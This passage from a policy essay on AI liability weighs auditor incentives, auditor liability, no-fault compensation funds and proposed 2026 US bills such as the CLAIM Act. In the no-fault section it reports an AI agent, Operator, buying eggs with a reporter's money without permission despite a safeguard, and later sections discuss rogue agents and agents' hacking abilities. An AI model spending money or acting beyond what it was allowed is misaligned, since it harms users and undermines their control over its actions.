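The law could double the damages for companies without an auditor, with the extra going to the victim or the government. Suppose an audit costs $3 million and an unaudited company has a 5% chance of owing $100 million in ordinary damages. Doubling the damages would add $5 million to the expected cost of going without an auditor, so the company would hire one. But a company with only $30 million would already lose everything under ordinary damages, so doubling them would not change its decision.

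Personal liability could influence the people who run such a company. A director with $10 million of personal wealth would care about a 5% chance of losing it, even if the company had nothing left to lose. But companies usually promise to cover their directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them, so legislatures would have to limit these protections for personal liability to be a real threat. An insurer might have some of the same effect by refusing to cover directors who had not hired an auditor.

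Personal liability could also encourage risk-taking. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that has caused one disaster may "gamble for resurrection" before the court rules, taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Directors who expect personal liability to take everything they own might do the same.

The rule about competitors' precautions would help where no technical standard exists, because one careful developer's practice would put pressure on the rest. It goes further than existing law. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for not supplying working radios, although few others in the industry supplied them. But the court first had to decide that radios were a reasonable precaution. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, a single competitor's use of a precaution could be enough. Developers might then hesitate to tell others about an expensive precaution,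 or quietly agree not to adopt it.

These proposals reward a company for having an auditor, even a poor one. "Competent" and "credibly independent" would need definitions, and California's planned register of auditors could supply part of them. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any such change could fully offset the incentive liability gives developers not to investigate, so he still wants mandatory checks.

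### Should auditors pay when they miss a danger?

Auditors traditionally owe little to strangers who lose money by relying on their audits. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for carelessly approving a bankrupt company's accounts. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Anyone might rely on published accounts, so a single mistake could ruin the accountants.

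American courts have been more willing to help people with physical injuries. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in a new pair of shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal. The publisher had taken on a duty of care towards buyers by endorsing the shoes for its own profit. An AI auditor whose certificate appears in a developer's advertising could face a similar claim. An auditor that reports only to a board committee is less exposed, because victims would not have relied on its report.

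Legislators have to decide how careless an auditor must be before it is liable, who can sue it, and how much of the loss it should bear. If a jury blames a bankrupt developer for 90% of a $100 million harm and its auditor for 10%, joint liability would let victims collect the full $100 million from the auditor. Under proportionate liability, the auditor would owe $10 million and the victims would bear the other $90 million.

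Joint liability compensates victims better, but it would probably drive auditors away from the developers that most need them. Auditors that stayed might qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could tell whether the system was safe. Proportionate liability with compulsory insurance seems more workable, if insurers will cover it. An auditor shouldn't be liable for overlooking evidence that the developer refused to show it, provided it disclosed the gap in its report. But an auditor that deliberately approved a dangerous system should be liable for the whole loss.

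### Liability, immunity and no-fault compensation

Haykel sorts policies on harm from AI agents into three approaches. Liability is the "stick", which deters companies and compensates victims. Immunity from liability is the "carrot", which companies get in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosures. No-fault compensation is the "net", which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Haykel calls for more research on how to combine the three.

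Immunity removes the main reason to commission a weak audit, because an honest report can no longer lead to a lawsuit against the company. This is its advantage over Ball's narrower safe harbour, which covers only misuse by customers. But victims can no longer sue, and the company's reason to be careful depends entirely on the quality of the audits.

No-fault compensation could restore payment to those victims. The United States combined the two for vaccines in 1986. Manufacturers pay a tax on each dose into a fund, and injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue. An official table lists injuries and a time limit for each. If someone develops a listed injury within its time limit, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it.

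Haykel's examples include several small losses that would suit a fund. In 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount. Jake Moffatt did take Air Canada to a tribunal after its chatbot wrongly promised him a discount, but the ruling came about 15 months after the conversation.

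If ten million people used such agents and one in 1,000 lost $30 a year, a fund would pay out $300,000, or three cents per user. Handling the claims could cost more than the losses, unless developers refunded simple errors automatically. A flat charge would also give a developer little reason to reduce its agents' errors. Charging each developer for the claims its own agents caused would fix that. Workers' compensation insurance works similarly, since employers with more workplace accidents usually pay more.

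A fund still has to establish that AI caused the loss, which is easy for an unwanted purchase or a crash. It is much harder for a teenager's suicide, because no one could write a table setting out which conversations, and how recent, justify presuming that a chatbot was responsible. Rejected job applicants would not know to apply to the fund. To cover catastrophes, a fund would need far more money than small charges could raise.

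### What the CLAIM Act would change

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release carried by Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

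The draft responds to a gap in existing law. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs doesn't help victims either. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer pays only if the employee has committed a tort. The law doesn't recognise software as capable of committing one.

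Under Trahan's draft, a plaintiff would no longer have to prove what the developer did wrong, so the shortage of independent experts would matter less. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer's agent caused the harm, which could be impossible if a hacker had used a downloaded model.

A narrower Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill covers criminal and civil liability and applies to the operators of agents as well as developers. The AI LEAD Act instead relies on product liability and would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

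Policy on AI liability and testing is unsettled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued for making AI companies liable for what they build, but he and other Trump allies want to rely on existing law rather than new rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

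Liability and testing should go together, because strict liability changes what an audit is worth to a developer. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, a good audit could help a developer show that a model's limits were reasonable. Under Trahan's draft, proof of care would not defeat the claim, so an audit would help the developer mainly by finding problems before they hurt anyone. The audit report could still help victims prove that the developer's agent was responsible, so some developers would prefer not to commission an audit.

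The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte, would require large frontier developers to undergo outside audits and report safety incidents, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The White House's AI task force has also told companies to disclose incidents immediately, but Eastland reports that it did not specify what would happen to those that don't. If Congress adopts strict liability, it will need to set a specific penalty for hiding an incident, large enough to outweigh what a company could lose in lawsuits by disclosing it.
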